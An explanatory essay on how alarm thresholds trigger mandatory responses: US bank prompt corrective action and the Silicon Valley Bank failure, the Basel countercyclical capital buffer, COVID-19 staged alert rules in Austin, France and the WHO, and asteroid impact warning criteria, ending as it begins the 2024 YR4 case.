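| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 6% or more | 4.5% or more | 4% or more | Limits on deposits raised through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 6% | Below 4.5% | Below 4% | A plan to restore capital, normally within 45 days; limits on growth and acquisitions |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 4% | Below 3% | Below 3% | At least one stronger measure, such as a forced share sale, a merger or the dismissal of managers |
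| Critically undercapitalised | – | – | – | – | Receivership, normally within 90 days, once tangible equity is 2% of total assets or less |

The first three ratios compare capital with risk-weighted assets, in which a government bond counts for less than a business loan. They differ in how strictly they define capital. Common equity is the strictest definition, and total capital includes some long-term debt. The leverage ratio compares tier 1 capital with all assets, whatever their risk. A bank must pass every test to stay in the top two categories.

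In receivership, the FDIC takes control of the bank, sells it or its assets, and pays the insured depositors. A supervisor can choose another course only if the FDIC agrees and the supervisor records why it would work better. That decision lapses after 90 days unless the supervisor renews it. Receivership becomes mandatory if the bank is still critically undercapitalised on average over the quarter that begins 270 days after it entered the category. The only exception is for a bank that meets several conditions, including positive net worth and rising or sustainable earnings, and that the heads of the supervisor and the FDIC both certify as viable.

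The 2% alarm level has a small margin. If a bank's accounts were accurate, closing it at 2% would leave enough to repay all depositors.

The latest change affects only the largest banks, which must also meet a supplementary leverage ratio that counts some commitments not on the balance sheet. Until recently, they needed a ratio of 6% to be well capitalised. OCC's *Modifications to the Enhanced Supplementary Leverage Ratio Standards* (2025), a bulletin from the supervisor of national banks, announced that the ratio would no longer be part of that definition from April 2026. Instead, these banks have a 3% minimum and a buffer of up to one percentage point above it. A bank that falls into the buffer faces increasingly strict limits on dividends and bonuses.

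The OCC's reason was that a leverage ratio treats safe and risky assets alike, so a high requirement discourages banks from holding safe, low-return assets such as government bonds. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Federal Banking Agencies Finalize the eSLR Rule, With Some Adjustments* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes the buffer as an "early warning" mechanism. The buffer does give warning before a bank reaches the 3% minimum, but the response starts later and is more gradual than under the old rule. A bank at 5% would previously have lost its well-capitalised status and now faces no restriction on this measure.

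### Why Congress removed the choice to wait

In the late 1970s, American savings and loan associations held mostly long-term, fixed-rate mortgages, which they funded with deposits. When market rates rose sharply, the associations had to pay depositors more while their mortgages earned the same. *Two Crises*, an FDIC staff study (Davison 2020), describes how this wiped out the industry's net worth. Supervisors allowed many insolvent associations to stay open, partly in the hope that rates would fall. Failures of banks and savings associations climbed for most of a decade and peaked in 1989.

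Delay was dangerous because an insolvent bank's owners have little left to lose. Suppose a savings bank has assets of $100 million and insured deposits of $105 million. Closing it now would cost the insurer $5 million and leave the owners with nothing. If it stays open, its owners might make an investment with an even chance of gaining $10 million or losing $20 million. The investment loses $5 million on average, but the owners get $5 million if it succeeds and are no worse off than under closure if it fails. The insurer pays nothing if it succeeds and $25 million if it fails, so its expected cost rises from $5 million to $12.5 million.

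Uninsured lenders would refuse to fund such a gamble, but insured depositors had no reason to withdraw their money. The FDIC's *Crisis and Response*, its history of the later 2008–2013 crisis, explains that insolvent institutions could stay open almost indefinitely by paying brokers to bring in insured deposits.

Supervisors also had reasons to wait. Closing a bank causes a visible loss that someone will be blamed for. If supervisors wait, the bank might recover, and if it doesn't, a successor may have to deal with the loss. *Bank Supervision*, a 1991 report by the Government Accountability Office, concluded that supervisors should have acted more forcefully in 37 of the 72 cases it reviewed. It proposed "tripwires" that would require supervisors to act when they found particular unsafe practices. From 1980 through 1994, more than 2,900 banks and savings institutions failed or needed a federal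 rescue. The FDIC later put the cost of the savings crisis to taxpayers at about $124 billion.

In December 1991, Congress required supervisors to act, but tied this duty mainly to banks' capital. The same law required supervisors to set numerical standards for asset quality and earnings, which would have added earlier triggers. In 1994, before these standards had been tested in a crisis, Congress stopped requiring them to be numerical and gave supervisors wide discretion over enforcing them.

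### How the rule performed from 2008 to 2011

Few banks failed between the mid-1990s and 2007, so the rule had no serious test until the financial crisis. Congressional Research Service (2014) counts 25 bank failures in 2008, 140 in 2009, 157 in 2010 and 92 in 2011.

GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) followed every insured bank from January 2006 to September 2010. In that time 569 banks fell into one of the three lowest categories:

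| Outcome by September 2010 | Banks |
|---|---|
| Failed | 270 |
| Still undercapitalised or on the FDIC's list of problem banks | 223 |
| Merged or wound up, with little or no loss to the insurer | 46 |
| Open, adequately capitalised and off the problem list | 30 |

Another 25 banks failed without first falling into any of these categories. The rule therefore flagged 92% of the banks that failed, and only about 5% of the banks it flagged had clearly recovered. A rule with so few false alarms may be sounding too late, and the losses suggest that this one was. All 270 failures after an alarm cost the insurance fund money, with a median loss of 27.7% of the bank's assets, compared with 29.1% for the 25 failures without an alarm. After GAO adjusted for the banks' financial condition, losses were one to three percentage points lower where the rule had applied, a difference that could easily be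 due to chance.

If the accounts had been right, closing a bank while its capital was still 2% of its assets would have caused no loss. Part of the losses came from selling failed banks' assets in a crisis, but much of the capital in the accounts had probably gone before the alarm sounded. Nearly half of the failed banks had spent two quarters or less in the lowest categories. Of those that failed after an alarm, 40% had skipped the first of these categories. By early 2011, failures since 2007 had cost the fund almost $60 billion. Its balance fell from $50.7 billion at the start of 2007 to minus $20.8 billion at the end of 2009.

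The FDIC and the Federal Reserve objected that the period was unusually hard because troubled banks could not find investors to provide new capital. GAO answered that a rule for bank distress has to work when distress is widespread. GAO's comparison leaves out one likely benefit, however. FDIC officials said many banks hold extra capital to stay clear of the categories, and a bank that survives for this reason never appears among the failures. Supervisors also valued the 90-day deadline because it helped them resist pressure to keep a bank open and gave buyers time to examine its assets, which led to higher bids. These benefits are a good reason to keep the mandatory response, but they do not solve the timing problem.

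### Why book capital falls late

A bank reports a loan at the amount the borrower owes, less an allowance for losses that its managers estimate. Suppose a bank with $8 million of capital has made $80 million of loans, and it will recover only half of the $8 million owed on loans that have gone bad. It has lost $4 million, half its capital, but its reported capital does not change until the managers raise the allowance. They are reluctant to do so if lower reported capital would bring restrictions. During the 2008 financial crisis, accounting rules also made banks wait until a loss was probable before recording it. Since 2023, all US banks have had to estimate losses over the whole life of a loan from the start, which should shorten the delay but still relies on managers' forecasts.

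Supervisors' ratings also lagged. At the end of 2006, only 50 of 8,681 insured banks were on the FDIC's problem list, the smallest share since its data began in 1980. By then, many banks had lent heavily to property developers, and the boom made those loans look safe. The FDIC says it entered the crisis with too few examiners and that its ratings did not broadly match the industry's condition until the third quarter of 2009.

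Supervisors often had warning early enough to act. Of 252 failed banks that GAO checked, more than 80% had been on a supervisor's watch list within two years of failing, typically for about 21 months. Among 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, 28% received no enforcement action until their last 90 days. Supervisors could choose whether to act on these early signs and often waited, much as they had in the 1980s. By the time capital fell low enough to trigger a mandatory response, it was too late to prevent most of the loss.

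### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender to technology companies, failed in March 2023 without triggering the rule. At the end of 2022, it reported total capital of about 16%, common equity of about 15% and a leverage ratio of about 8%, all far above the levels required of a well-capitalised bank.

The bank had invested heavily in long-term bonds when interest rates were low, and their market value fell as rates rose. Bonds that had cost about $91 billion would have sold for about $76 billion, but accounting rules let the bank record them at cost because it had said it would hold them to maturity. The unrealised loss of $15 billion was nearly as large as the parent group's equity of $16 billion. Deducting the loss, before any allowance for tax, would have left equity of about $1 billion, or 0.5% of assets, well below the 2% that leads to receivership.

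The case for leaving such losses out depends on depositors staying. If they stay, the bank can hold its government-backed bonds until they repay in full, and it gains from higher market rates as long as depositors accept low interest. But more than 90% of this bank's deposits were above the insured limit, so its customers had good reason to leave at the first sign of trouble. The size of the hidden loss and the share of uninsured deposits would together have been a much better warning than capital alone.

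On 8 March 2023, the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on the sale of other bonds and a plan to raise new capital. The next day, customers withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of all deposits, and the bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on 10 March. California's regulator closed it that morning. Under prompt corrective action, an undercapitalised bank normally has 45 days just to submit a plan for restoring its capital. The FDIC first estimated that the failure would cost it about $20 billion.

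The Federal Reserve's review of its own conduct, published that April, found that the bank had 31 unresolved supervisory criticisms when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Supervisors had started work on an enforcement agreement in 2022 but had not finished it. As in 2008, they had seen serious weaknesses, but no rule required them to act.

### Several indicators, or market prices?

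GAO recommended adding triggers that do not depend on capital. It tested a statistical model using earnings, bad loans, easily sold securities, unstable funding and the concentration of lending in a few sectors. In early 2008, the model gave an average probability of failure over the next year of about 20% for banks that later failed without first triggering an alarm, compared with about 3% for healthy banks. Bad loans were especially informative, with an increase of one standard deviation raising a typical bank's chance of failure from 2.8% to 7.8%.

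A probability of 20% also means that four out of five such banks would survive the year. Putting them all into receivership would be far too costly, but stopping their dividends or sending in examiners might be worthwhile. The additional indicators therefore suit the early stages of a staged rule, while the last stage would still depend on capital. Kupiec (2016), in *Fixing prompt corrective action*, favours a single measure that compares a bank's capital and reserves with its bad assets, partly because depositors could use it too.

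The FDIC warned that triggers based on anything other than capital had a "greater risk of unintended consequences". Supervisors had tried in the 1990s to build loan concentration into capital requirements but had not found a reliable measure. Some indicators also suit only certain banks. A farm lender, for example, will always have concentrated loans. These are reasons for a modest first response, but GAO's evidence counts against relying on capital alone. The UNSW Centre for Law, Markets and Regulation's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Reports to Congress on Prompt Corrective Action* (2011) records that the council of US financial regulators sent Congress a report on GAO's findings and possible changes. Supervisors have since raised the required tier 1 ratios and added the common equity test, but the five categories still depend mainly on capital.

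Another proposal is to use market prices, which change daily and do not depend on managers' estimates. The market value of the bonds that Silicon Valley Bank held would have exposed its problem, but its share price would not have. Its shares were still worth about $16 billion, roughly 7.5% of its assets, on the day of its announcement, and they collapsed only as the run began. Many small banks also have no available share price, and in GAO's study the median bank that failed after an alarm had assets of $263 million.

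Prices can also become less useful as a signal once supervisors act on them, a problem that Philip Bond, Itay Goldstein and Edward Prescott analysed in *Market-Based Corrective Actions* (2010). If investors expect supervisors to rescue a weak bank when its price falls, the price may not fall, and supervisors learn less from it. If investors expect a response that would wipe out shareholders, they may sell early and push a sound bank's price through the alarm level. Depositors who see the fall may then run. Silicon Valley Bank's attempt to raise capital, a sensible response to its losses, set off such a panic. Supervisors could reduce this danger by averaging prices over several months and keeping the first response small, but both would make a market trigger slower, and slowness is the fault it is meant to correct.

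### The countercyclical buffer

Prompt corrective action deals with one bank at a time, but a lending boom can weaken many banks at once while each still looks healthy. In 2010, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, introduced a countercyclical capital buffer. Authorities raise it during a credit boom and release it in a downturn, so that banks can absorb losses without cutting their lending.

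The guiding variable is the credit-to-GDP gap. Credit here means all borrowing by households and non-financial businesses, as a percentage of a year's national income. The gap is the difference, in percentage points, between this ratio and its long-term trend. To find the trend, statisticians choose the values τ that minimise

Σ(yₜ − τₜ)² + λ Σ[(τₜ₊₁ − τₜ) − (τₜ − τₜ₋₁)]²

where y is the credit ratio in each quarter. The first term keeps the trend close to the data and the second keeps it smooth. The committee set λ at 400,000, which produces a very slow-moving trend, and uses only the data available at the time.

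The guide has a lower level of 2 percentage points and an upper level of 10. Below 2 the buffer is zero, above 10 it is 2.5% of risk-weighted assets, and in between

buffer = 2.5% × (gap − 2) / 8

If credit is 150% of GDP and its trend is 144%, the gap is 6 percentage points and the buffer is 1.25%. A bank with $100 billion of risk-weighted assets would need another $1.25 billion of capital. Banks normally have a year to comply with an increase, so the committee wanted the gap to pass the lower level at least two or three years before a crisis.

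Economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the committee, chose the variable by testing candidates such as credit growth, property prices and bank profits against past banking crises in several dozen countries. *Anchoring Countercyclical Capital Buffers* (2011), by Mathias Drehmann, Claudio Borio and Kostas Tsatsaronis, describes the method. The economists tried many alarm levels for each candidate. At each level, they divided the share of calm periods with a false alarm by the share of crises signalled. They then looked for the lowest ratio among the levels that signalled at least two-thirds of crises. For example, a hypothetical level that signals 80% of crises and gives false alarms in 24% of calm periods has a ratio of 0.30. One that signals 70% with false alarms in 14% has a ratio of 0.20 and would be chosen. The credit gap was the best signal for building up the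 buffer but a poor one for releasing it, because credit falls slowly after a crisis begins.

Critics doubt that the gap is reliable when authorities need it. Rochelle Edge and Ralf Meisenzahl (2011) compared the US gap as officials would have calculated it at the time with the gap calculated from later data. The revisions were as large as the gap itself, mostly because the end of a trend is hard to estimate without later data. Rafael Repullo and Jesús Saurina (2011) noted that the ratio also rises when GDP falls. If credit equals GDP and GDP then shrinks by 5%, the ratio rises from 100% to about 105%. With an unchanged trend and a gap already above 2, the guide would add about 1.6 percentage points to the buffer during a recession. A long boom also raises the trend, so the gap can stay negative for years afterwards, even as credit starts to grow again.

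The committee had anticipated some of this and told authorities to combine the guide with judgement. Many authorities have since moved further away from the guide. The UK, for example, aims to keep its buffer at 2% in normal times so that it can release the buffer when a shock comes without warning, as one did in March 2020. This approach depends less on predicting crises, but banks bear the cost of the buffer even in calm years.

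### Setting the level from preferences

When there are few past crises to learn from, the alarm level that fits them best may depend heavily on chance, and each new observation can shift it. A warning may then appear or disappear because the level has moved, even though the danger has not changed.

Sarlin and von Schweinitz (2021), in *Optimizing Policymakers' Loss Functions in Crisis Prediction*, propose setting the level before looking at the data. They use the cost-based alarm formula, with the costs rescaled to add up to 1. If a missed crisis costs μ and a false alarm costs 1 − μ, the alarm should sound when the modelled probability of a crisis exceeds 1 − μ. A policymaker who considers a missed crisis four times as costly as a false alarm has a μ of 0.8 and should act above a probability of 20%. They also tried a second method, which gives costly errors more weight when estimating the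 model and then uses a fixed level of 50%.

They compared both methods with the usual fitted levels in two published models, one of currency crises and one of wider financial crises, and in simulated data where they knew the true risks. The fitted levels kept changing as data arrived, while the levels set from preferences stayed the same and, on average, predicted cases outside the data used to fit the model at least as well.

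The result also applies to single indicators such as the credit gap, if economists first estimate how the probability of a crisis rises with the gap. The probability chosen to trigger the alarm then stays fixed, though the corresponding gap may change as that estimate improves. The method needs a model whose probabilities are right on average. If the model underestimates every risk by half, an alarm set at 20% will not sound until the true probability reaches 40%.

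Policymakers also need to know how they are weighing missed crises against false alarms. A common alternative gives equal weight to the share of pre-crisis periods missed and the share of calm periods with a false alarm. Because calm periods are far more numerous, this makes one missed pre-crisis period count for more than one false alarm. If 20% of periods come shortly before a crisis, a miss counts four times as much as a false alarm. If only 5% do, it counts 19 times as much.

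## Epidemics: hospital admissions as the trigger for restrictions

Hospital admissions, like bank capital, are a late signal, but the delay comes from the disease rather than from managers putting off recording losses. In 2020, people who caught COVID-19 took about five days on average to develop symptoms and, if they became seriously ill, about six more to reach hospital. Admissions would therefore keep rising for a week or two after a city closed its bars and restaurants, so a city that waited until its hospitals were full would have acted too late.

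Many governments introduced staged alert systems in 2020, but few explained how they had chosen their levels. Austin, Texas, was one of the few that did. In May 2020 the city adopted a system that a task force of scientists, health officials, hospital managers and elected leaders had designed for its metropolitan area of about 2.2 million people. *Design of COVID-19 staged alert systems to ensure healthcare capacity* (Yang, Sürer and colleagues, 2021) describes the method and compares the resulting rule with four alternatives.

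### Choosing the variable

The main danger was that intensive care units (ICUs) would run out of beds or nurses to staff them. Four variables might have given warning: confirmed cases, deaths, occupied beds and new hospital admissions.

The number of confirmed cases depends on how many people get tested. Fox, Lachmann and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time pandemic surveillance using hospital admissions and mobility data*, estimate that Austin detected just under 25% of infections in March 2020 and 70% that December, so the same case count could reflect very different numbers of infections. Case counts also gave no earlier warning than hospital admissions. In a national survey from September 2020, people with symptoms waited 2.5 days on average to seek a test and another 3.7 days for the result. With five days of incubation, a case entered the statistics 11 or 12 days after infection, about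 when a seriously ill patient entered hospital.

Deaths are a more reliable sign of how far the disease has spread, but they lag by several weeks. Bed occupancy is also reliable, but it includes patients admitted weeks earlier, so it falls slowly after a peak. A rule based on it may therefore keep restrictions in place for too long.

New admissions avoid most of these problems. Fox and colleagues found that daily admissions in Austin had a correlation of 0.94 with the number of COVID-19 patients in intensive care six days later. The highest correlation for cases was 0.68, at five days. Admissions also fluctuated less from day to day. These results cover the first year of the pandemic, so they confirm a choice the task force had already made. Few places published daily admissions at the time, so Austin had to collect the figures from every hospital in the area.

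### Calculating the levels

In June 2020, Austin's hospitals estimated they had 1,500 beds for COVID-19 patients, including 331 in intensive care. By August, about 30% of their COVID-19 patients were in intensive care. At that rate, the 331 beds would fill when the hospitals had about 1,100 COVID-19 patients in total, so intensive care was the tighter limit.

The city's leaders wanted to prevent a surge that hospitals could not handle and to keep restrictions short. Yang and colleagues turned these goals into an exact aim. Over the next 12 months, the rule had to give at least 95% assurance that the number of ICU patients would stay within 331. Among the rules that met this condition, the best was the one with the lowest expected cost of restrictions:

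minimise E[Σ c(sₜ)] subject to P(ICU patients ≤ 331 on every day) ≥ 0.95

Here sₜ is the stage in force on day t and c(sₜ) is the penalty for a day in that stage. Planners only have to decide how small the chance of an overwhelmed hospital should be, without putting a price on one as they would have to in the cost formula for a single alarm.

To predict what each rule would do, the researchers simulated the epidemic. Their model moves people between groups such as susceptible, infected, hospitalised and recovered, with an element of chance at each step, and treats people of different ages and health risks separately. The transmission rate depends on the stage:

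| Stage | Example measures | Reduction in transmission | Reproduction number | Daily penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | Advice to wear masks and keep a distance | 51.3% | 2.29 | 1 |
| Yellow | Compulsory masks, some limits on bars and indoor dining | 60.3% | 1.87 | 10 |
| Orange | Compulsory masks, no indoor dining, only small gatherings | 69.2% | 1.45 | 100 |
| Red | Stay-at-home order | 78.2% | 1.02 | 1,000 |

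The reproduction number here is the average number of people each infected person would infect in a population without immunity. The researchers estimated the reductions by fitting the model to Austin's hospital data from February to October 2020. They set the penalties by judgement, assuming that each stage costs ten times as much per day as the one below it.

A computer then searched for the cheapest set of levels that kept at least 95% of 300 simulated epidemics within the limit, and the researchers tested that set on 300 new simulations. The rule tightened restrictions when the seven-day average of daily admissions rose above a level and relaxed them when it fell below the same level. The researchers required at least 14 days in each stage instead of setting a lower level for relaxing restrictions.

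For the year from October 2020, the search set the yellow level at 10 admissions a day, orange at 20 and red at 120. The gap between orange and red is wide partly because a day of lockdown carries the same penalty as ten days in orange. Entering orange early and staying there for months is therefore worthwhile if it avoids a long lockdown.

### Five rules compared

Yang and colleagues ran the same simulations with four other rules. Two also use admissions, one with only two stages (yellow and red) and one with levels chosen to protect total hospital bed capacity. The third comes from France's alert system and the fourth from the Harvard Global Health Institute's reopening criteria.

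| Rule | Variable | Level for lockdown | Median days of lockdown | Chance of exceeding 331 ICU beds | Median peak of ICU patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised, four stages | Daily admissions | 120 | 14 | 2.7% | 255 |
| Optimised, two stages | Daily admissions | 90 | 65 | 1.7% | 268 |
| Optimised for total hospital beds | Daily admissions | 200 | 0 | 20% | 275 |
| France | Share of ICU beds occupied by COVID-19 patients | 60% | 39 | 38% | 312 |
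| Harvard | New cases per 100,000 people a day | 25 | 42 | 0% | 122 |

The rule for total hospital beds shows the effect of the level most clearly, because it has the same yellow and orange levels as the optimised rule but a red level of 200 instead of 120. The higher red level removes the lockdown from the typical simulation but makes an overflow about seven times as likely. Planners who had protected the wrong kind of bed would have unknowingly accepted that risk.

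Having more stages mostly reduces time in lockdown. The two-stage rule is about as safe as the four-stage one, with overflows in 5 of 300 simulations compared with 8, but its median lockdown is more than four times as long. The orange stage slows the epidemic enough to make most of that lockdown unnecessary. But orange is also a heavy burden, and counting only days in red leaves it out. On 1 January 2021, 85% of the simulations were in orange. Even if the four-stage rule spent every day outside lockdown in orange, its typical total penalty over the year would be about 48,500 with the researchers' weights, against about 68,000 for the two-stage rule. In that case, it would lose its advantage if the penalty for a day in orange were more than about 16% of the penalty for a day in red, instead of the assumed 10%.

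France's rule leads to more lockdown and more ICU overflow than the optimised rule. It starts a lockdown in Austin at 199 ICU patients, when many of the people who will need the remaining beds are already infected. The Harvard rule is too cautious. ICUs never overflowed under it in 300 simulations, but in the typical simulation more than 200 ICU beds were empty at the peak and the city spent six weeks in lockdown.

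These last two results do not show how good occupancy and case counts are as variables. The researchers optimised the levels for admissions but used the French and Harvard levels unchanged. They simulated only half of the French rule, which in practice also required a high rate of infection. The simulation favours case counts because it assumes that testing always finds one infection in ten. On that assumption, 25 cases per 100,000 people means 5,500 infections a day in Austin. If testing found 70%, the same count would mean fewer than 800, and the lockdown would start when the epidemic was a seventh of the size.

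### Late variables, delay and strictness

Tran Kiem, Crépey and colleagues (2021) reached a different conclusion about the best variable in a French modelling study, *Lockdown as a last resort option in case of COVID-19 epidemic rebound*. They set a limit of 62 ICU beds per million people, or 4,000 for mainland France, and calculated the value each indicator would have on the last day when a lockdown could still keep the country within that limit. They then varied the share of hospital patients who need intensive care, which had fallen by almost half during France's first wave.

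If the epidemic doubled every ten days, the lockdown had to start at 3.2 to 3.3 ICU admissions a day per million people, or at 29 to 30 occupied ICU beds per million. These levels hardly depended on severity, but the corresponding level for all hospital admissions ranged from 19 to 30 a day per million, so a planner who misjudged the severity could set the trigger at a badly wrong level. Austin's rule, which uses hospital admissions, has this weakness because the share of the city's COVID-19 patients in intensive care fell from 45% to 30% between March and August 2020.

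Austin's planners wanted a variable that gave early warning, while the French researchers wanted one whose trigger level would stay right even if their assumptions were wrong. Occupancy can also work as a trigger if the level is low enough. In the French study, the lockdown starts while fewer than half of the available beds are full, well below the 60% in France's actual rule. That lockdown also shrinks the epidemic quickly, as France's first one did, whereas the red stage in the Austin model only holds the epidemic roughly steady. The French levels depend heavily on how long patients stay. If the average ICU stay is 11.6 days instead of 17.6, the lockdown can wait until ICU admissions reach 4.5 per million.

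Tran Kiem and colleagues also found that earlier lockdowns were shorter. One that began at 2.1 ICU admissions per million lasted 43 days, and one that began at 10 lasted 59. The cost formula treats the cost of acting as fixed, but here that cost rises the longer the authority waits. This favours a lower alarm level, provided that a lockdown will be needed. In the model, some slow-growing epidemics stayed within the limit without one.

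Abernethy and Glass (2022), in *Optimal COVID-19 lockdown strategies in an age-structured SEIR model of Northern Ireland*, simulated lockdowns that began up to 20 days after the number of hospital patients passed a chosen level. The lockdowns ranged from a 25% cut in transmission for 15 days to a 75% cut for 60 days. Prompt action mattered more than strictness for keeping down the peak number of patients. *Modeling robust COVID-19 intensive care unit occupancy thresholds for imposing mitigation*, a study of Chicago, likewise found that stricter measures could not make up for a delay, because ICU numbers keep rising for about two weeks after restrictions begin.

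For total deaths, however, Abernethy and Glass found that the strictness and duration of a lockdown mattered more than its timing. A somewhat later lockdown could save more lives, because a very early one left most people without immunity when it ended, and the disease came back. If a vaccine was on its way, the lowest alarm levels were best again. The right level therefore depends on which harm the authority most wants to prevent and on whether restrictions can delay infections until something better, such as a vaccine, is available.

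### Austin's alarms and the state's orders

Austin numbered its stages from 1 to 5 (red). Stages 3, 4 and 5 originally began at 5, 20 and 70 admissions a day. In late June 2020, as average daily admissions reached 52, the city raised the levels for Stages 3 and 4 to 10 and 40. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin Public Health revises risk-based guidelines chart* reports that Stage 5 would begin between 70 and 123, and sooner if admissions were rising fast. The average peaked at 75 in July, but the city did not announce Stage 5.

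Officials also used their discretion as admissions fell. In August the average dropped to 29, which pointed to Stage 3, but they stayed in Stage 4 because too many tests were still positive. Mark Escott, the area's interim health authority, was considering replacing admissions with cases and test results as the main indicator, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin Public Health moves away from COVID hospital admissions as key indicator*. That same month his department received a backlog of 2,200 cases, some from April, and admissions remained the main indicator.

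In October, the hospitals reduced their estimate of ICU capacity from 331 beds to 200 because they had more patients with other illnesses and too few staff. A new calculation showed that the orange and red stages should start earlier. The city delayed the announcement until admissions began to rise because it feared losing the public's trust. In November, it lowered the level for Stage 4 from 40 to 30 and the level for Stage 5 to 50.

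The average passed 50 in mid-December, and on 23 December, when it was about 54, the city announced Stage 5 for the first time. In Community Impact's *Travis County moves to Stage 5 under COVID-19 risk guidelines* (2020), Escott warned that "if you wait to pull the alarm until the hospitals are already full," the surge will continue until it overwhelms them. But the stages were only guidelines. The model's red stage was a stay-at-home order, whereas Stage 5 advised people not to meet anyone outside their household and restaurants to serve only takeaway food.

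On 29 December, the mayor and the head of the county government went further and ordered restaurants to stop serving diners indoors late at night over the New Year holiday. Two courts let the order stand, but the Supreme Court of Texas blocked it on 1 January, as The Texas Tribune (2021) reported. Governor Greg Abbott had issued a statewide order in October that overrode stricter local rules. Community Impact's *COVID-19 hospitalizations in Travis County exceed previous peak* (2021) gives an average of 76.6 admissions three days after the ruling.

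The governor's order had its own threshold, based on hospital occupancy. *Governor Abbott Issues Executive Order To Open Bars In Qualifying Counties* (Office of the Texas Governor, 2020) sets it at 15% of a region's hospital capacity. If COVID-19 patients exceeded that share for seven days in a row, most businesses had to cut their maximum occupancy from 75% to 50% and bars had to close. The Austin region met this condition on 10 January, 18 days after the city announced Stage 5. The number of ICU patients peaked two days later at 190, just below the capacity of 200, so the binding restrictions came too late to affect the peak.

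Yang and colleagues credit the move to Stage 5 with narrowly preventing an overflow. Voluntary caution may well have helped too. Fox and colleagues found that their forecasts were most often too high just after Austin entered its strictest stage, perhaps because people had heard the warnings and changed their behaviour. By March 2021, the county had 73 COVID-19 deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 161 for Texas. But nobody can say how Austin would have fared without the system, since cities differ in age, income and other ways. The mayor and Escott also co-authored both papers.

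The Delta variant next tested the system in summer 2021. The governor had earlier allowed some local restrictions in regions above 15%, but a new order on 29 July removed that exception and ended all COVID-19 limits on businesses (Wiggins, 2021, *New Abbott executive order bans local mask, vaccine requirements*). A week later, with the average at 67, Austin announced Stage 5 again, but local officials could no longer attach a compulsory response to it. By 11 August, the region of 2.4 million people had two staffed ICU beds left (Ament, 2021, *Unvaccinated COVID-19 Patients Contributing To Shortage Of Available ICU Beds*).

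During the second winter, the Omicron variant exposed a weakness in using hospital admissions as the trigger. Just before Christmas 2021, the rate of new cases and the share of positive tests had both passed their Stage 5 levels, but average admissions were only 16, a Stage 3 level. CultureMap Austin reported that the average had reached 36 by 28 December. The city moved to Stage 5 in January, when the average was 74, and again could only give advice. Case counts would have triggered Stage 5 weeks earlier. It is harder to say whether that would have been justified, because vaccination had changed how many infections led to a hospital stay.

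### The World Health Organization's global alerts

Most countries did not publish timely hospital data, so the World Health Organization (WHO) had to use another variable for its own alert system. From May 2021 to June 2022, it assessed 237 countries and territories every week to find those whose hospitals might soon be overwhelmed. It responded by offering them help, such as money, tests, oxygen equipment or staff.

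*WHO Global Situational Alert System* (McMenamin, Kolmer and colleagues, 2023) describes how the system worked. An algorithm used reported cases and deaths to predict how many people per million would die of COVID-19 in the next five weeks, with a correction for unreported deaths. Deaths occur late in an outbreak, but predicting them from cases let WHO use them as an early signal. The predicted death rate placed each country in one of five levels. Staff then assessed the pressure on hospitals, unusual signs such as a jump in positive tests, and problems such as armed conflict, giving less weight to information they did not trust. WHO teams agreed on the final level, and countries rated "High" or above went on a watchlist. In a typical week, cases and deaths alone would have missed 44% of these alerts.

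The researchers compared the alert levels with hospital data where they could find any. The rank correlation was 0.52 with the number of COVID-19 patients in hospital and 0.35 with the number in intensive care. If we pick two reports at random, each for one country in one week, and their alert levels differ, the report with the higher level will also have more hospital patients per head at least three times out of four, and more ICU patients per head at least two times out of three. Guessing would be right half the time. The system therefore tracked hospital pressure moderately well and intensive care less well, although patient numbers per head are a rough measure of pressure because countries have different numbers of beds.

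Its timing varied more. It gave many European countries over two months' warning before cases peaked, but many African countries no more than two weeks. Luxembourg joined the watchlist only when its hospital numbers were near their peak. Romania received a "High" alert seven weeks before its cases peaked in October 2021, but the WHO did not send an incident manager until the middle of that month, when most of the lead time had passed.

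The comparison with hospital data also mainly covers countries with good health surveillance, where alerts tended to come earliest. In poorer countries, alerts sometimes came too late for supplies to arrive before the surge.

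## Asteroids: impact probability as the trigger for warnings

Asteroid warnings use the probability of an impact itself as the trigger, rather than a proxy such as hospital admissions or bank capital. After tracking an asteroid for a few weeks, astronomers can calculate the chance that it will hit Earth on a particular day years ahead. Two international groups, both set up in 2014 on United Nations recommendations, have agreed what should happen as that chance rises. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), which NASA coordinates, links observatories with the centres that calculate orbits. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG), which the European Space Agency (ESA) chairs, brings together the space agencies that might have to deflect an asteroid.

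### The agreed criteria

The groups presented their criteria to a UN committee in IAWN and SMPAG's *Status report by the International Asteroid Warning Network* (2017):

| Response | Probability of impact | Size | Time until impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAWN issues a warning | Above 1% | Above 10 metres | Any |
| Authorities start planning on the ground | Above 10% | Above 20 metres | Within 20 years |
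| SMPAG starts planning space missions | Above 1% | Above 50 metres | Within 50 years |

The paper describes the 1% level as a compromise between being "overly alarmist" and warning too late. It adds that people can easily understand the figure and that a warning shows the network is working. The 20-metre minimum for ground planning reflects the unexpectedly severe effects of an asteroid about 18 metres across that exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, in 2013.

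Planning for a space mission starts at a lower impact probability than planning on the ground, even though a mission would cost far more than an evacuation plan. This is because a spacecraft takes years to build and more years to reach its target, while local planners can do little until astronomers know roughly where the asteroid might fall.

Size usually has to be estimated from a proxy, because most telescopes see an asteroid only as a point of light. If H is its absolute magnitude (its brightness at a standard distance, with lower numbers for brighter objects) and a is the share of sunlight it reflects, its diameter in kilometres is about

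D = 1,329 × 10^(−H/5) / √a

An asteroid with an H of 23.9 is about 40 metres across if it reflects 30% of sunlight and 90 metres across if it reflects 6%. The larger one would have more than 11 times the mass. When only brightness is known, SMPAG's *Recommended Criteria & Thresholds for Action for Potential NEO Impact Threat* treats an H of 26 as equivalent to 50 metres, on the stated assumption that the object is very dark and reflects only 3%. This is deliberately cautious, since most errors will overestimate the asteroid's size.

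### The first warning

On 27 December 2024, a telescope in Chile discovered an asteroid that had passed Earth two days earlier. Astronomers named it 2024 YR4 and soon estimated about a 0.05% chance that it would hit Earth on 22 December 2032. *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 and the International Coordination* (Borzych, 2025), a review for NASA, describes what followed.

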